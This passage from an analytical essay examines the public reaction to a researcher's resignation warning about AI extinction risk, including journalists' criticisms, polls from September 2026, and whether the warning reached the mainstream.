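Journalists most often complained that Coxon gave no details. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and wanted proof of specific negligence that somebody could correct. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck News* objected that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted emails, screenshots or the name of a project that a regulator could stop.

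The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* defended Coxon's argument as more specific than the summaries of it. The article says Coxon accepted that the safety work was real but thought it was not enough given the pressure on the companies. In his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone. In the thread, he hoped that American companies would agree to slow down and wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

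The complaint is fair about Coxon's accusation that two companies acted irresponsibly, because he cited no incident or document that readers could check. But he also testified about what his colleagues believed, and a colleague's confirmation is the right evidence for that. Marcus, a long-standing critic of extinction warnings, valued the thread for that testimony. He rejected its prediction because he thinks that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine would kill every human, and that technical skill does not make someone an expert on how the world works.

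Critics also pointed to Coxon's short time at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Marcus replied to such attacks that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, mostly at OpenAI. His short stay makes him a weaker witness about Anthropic, but Hubinger, who still works there, made the more striking statement.

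Forlini partly defends Coxon on the grounds that he gave up something of value and made it easier for others to speak. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from exaggerating the company's power. A researcher with no secret documents may also find his example easier to follow than a traditional whistleblower's.

Some people objected to spreading the fear at all. The engineer Bryan Cantrill recalled in *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026) that, as a student, he ran into a crowded university computer room and shouted that a virus was spreading. The prank caused a panic that he and his friends could not stop. The comparison works as a reminder that people tend to trust technologists about technology, but Cantrill knew that his virus did not exist, while the replies suggest that Coxon meant what he wrote.

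### What the polls of September 2026 can show

If the post changed what Americans thought, polls taken before and after it should differ. In August, before the post, the Existential Risk Observatory found that 34 percent of its American participants named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, so the post cannot have caused the rise to that level. Several organisations published polls in the weeks after the post.

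The earliest was a *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults, which the London firm Public First ran online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the poll asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September, and a Quinnipiac University poll on 30 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll on 8 October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

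| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| CBS News, published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
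| AP-NORC, reported 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Politico's three answers add up to 63 percent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses that figure, while The Express Tribune rounded it up to about two thirds. Fewer than two fifths of the sample chose one of the two strongest answers. The published margin of error of 2.2 points matches the simple formula for 2,064 people, so it does not include any extra uncertainty from weighting.

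The 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent come from different questions, one about the size of the risk and the other about concern, so they do not show a 10-point rise during September. CBS asked a still broader question, about AI systems harming people on their own, which could happen without any threat to humanity.

In September, Quinnipiac also repeated a question from March, and 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34 percent thought the opposite. Quinnipiac described this as little changed, even though the break-outs and Coxon's resignation had happened in between. So the warnings did not visibly make Americans more negative about AI in general. They could still have made people more afraid of extinction, since the question only covered daily life.

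Politico's results on sincerity come closer to what Coxon was trying to establish. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. This is favorable to Coxon, who had just written "This is not a marketing stunt", but without results for the same question from August, it could equally reflect what people already thought before the post.

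The polls differ most on what to do. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options. 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Much of the support for a pause seems to come from people who would choose a slowdown if a pollster offered one.

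Even if the post persuaded many people, such polls might not show it. If 30 million American adults saw Coxon's warning and it convinced a tenth of them that AI could cause extinction, that would be 3 million people. But the country has about 270 million adults, so the national figure would rise by just over 1 point, too little for a poll of 2,000 people to detect. Repeating the Observatory's survey with another 300 participants could detect only a rise of about 8 points or more, and any such rise would also include the effect of other news.

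Other warnings followed within days. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The Politico poll also began on 13 September, so its results cannot be used to separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Amodei's response.

### The first mainstream warning?

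A heading in Forlini's article calls this the first time an AI warning has "truly gone mainstream", though in the text she writes only that it "might be". Part of her evidence is a group chat of reporters who don't cover technology, one of whom asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Merchant (2026), a critic who does not believe AI will exterminate humanity, also reports in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* getting questions about extinction from people who seldom talk about AI. Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that his family kept messaging him about it.

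These anecdotes are of some use because view counts don't measure whether people talked about a post offline. But people who write about technology are more likely than most to get such questions from friends, and there were similar stories in the spring of 2023. Snoop Dogg had wondered aloud about Hinton's warning, *TIME* had put the end of humanity on its cover, and a reporter had raised the subject at the White House.

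Politicians of both American parties responded to Coxon within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, which paddo notes he was already drafting. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. These responses were faster and blunter than anything politicians had said in the days after Hinton's resignation. But Coxon's warning was not the first to get governments' attention. An executive order and a summit of 28 countries had followed the earlier warnings by the end of 2023.

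View counts cannot show which warning reached more people, because they favour warnings that began as posts. Hinton gave his to a newspaper and Yudkowsky published his in a magazine, so millions of people may have read or heard about them without being included in a comparable view count.

The Observatory's surveys are a better guide to what people remembered. Most of the growth in unprompted awareness came well after the headlines of 2023 and before Coxon resigned. In 2023 the warning reached the mass media and governments, but most people did not think of AI when asked what could end humanity. By the time Coxon's post appeared, about a third of the participants did.
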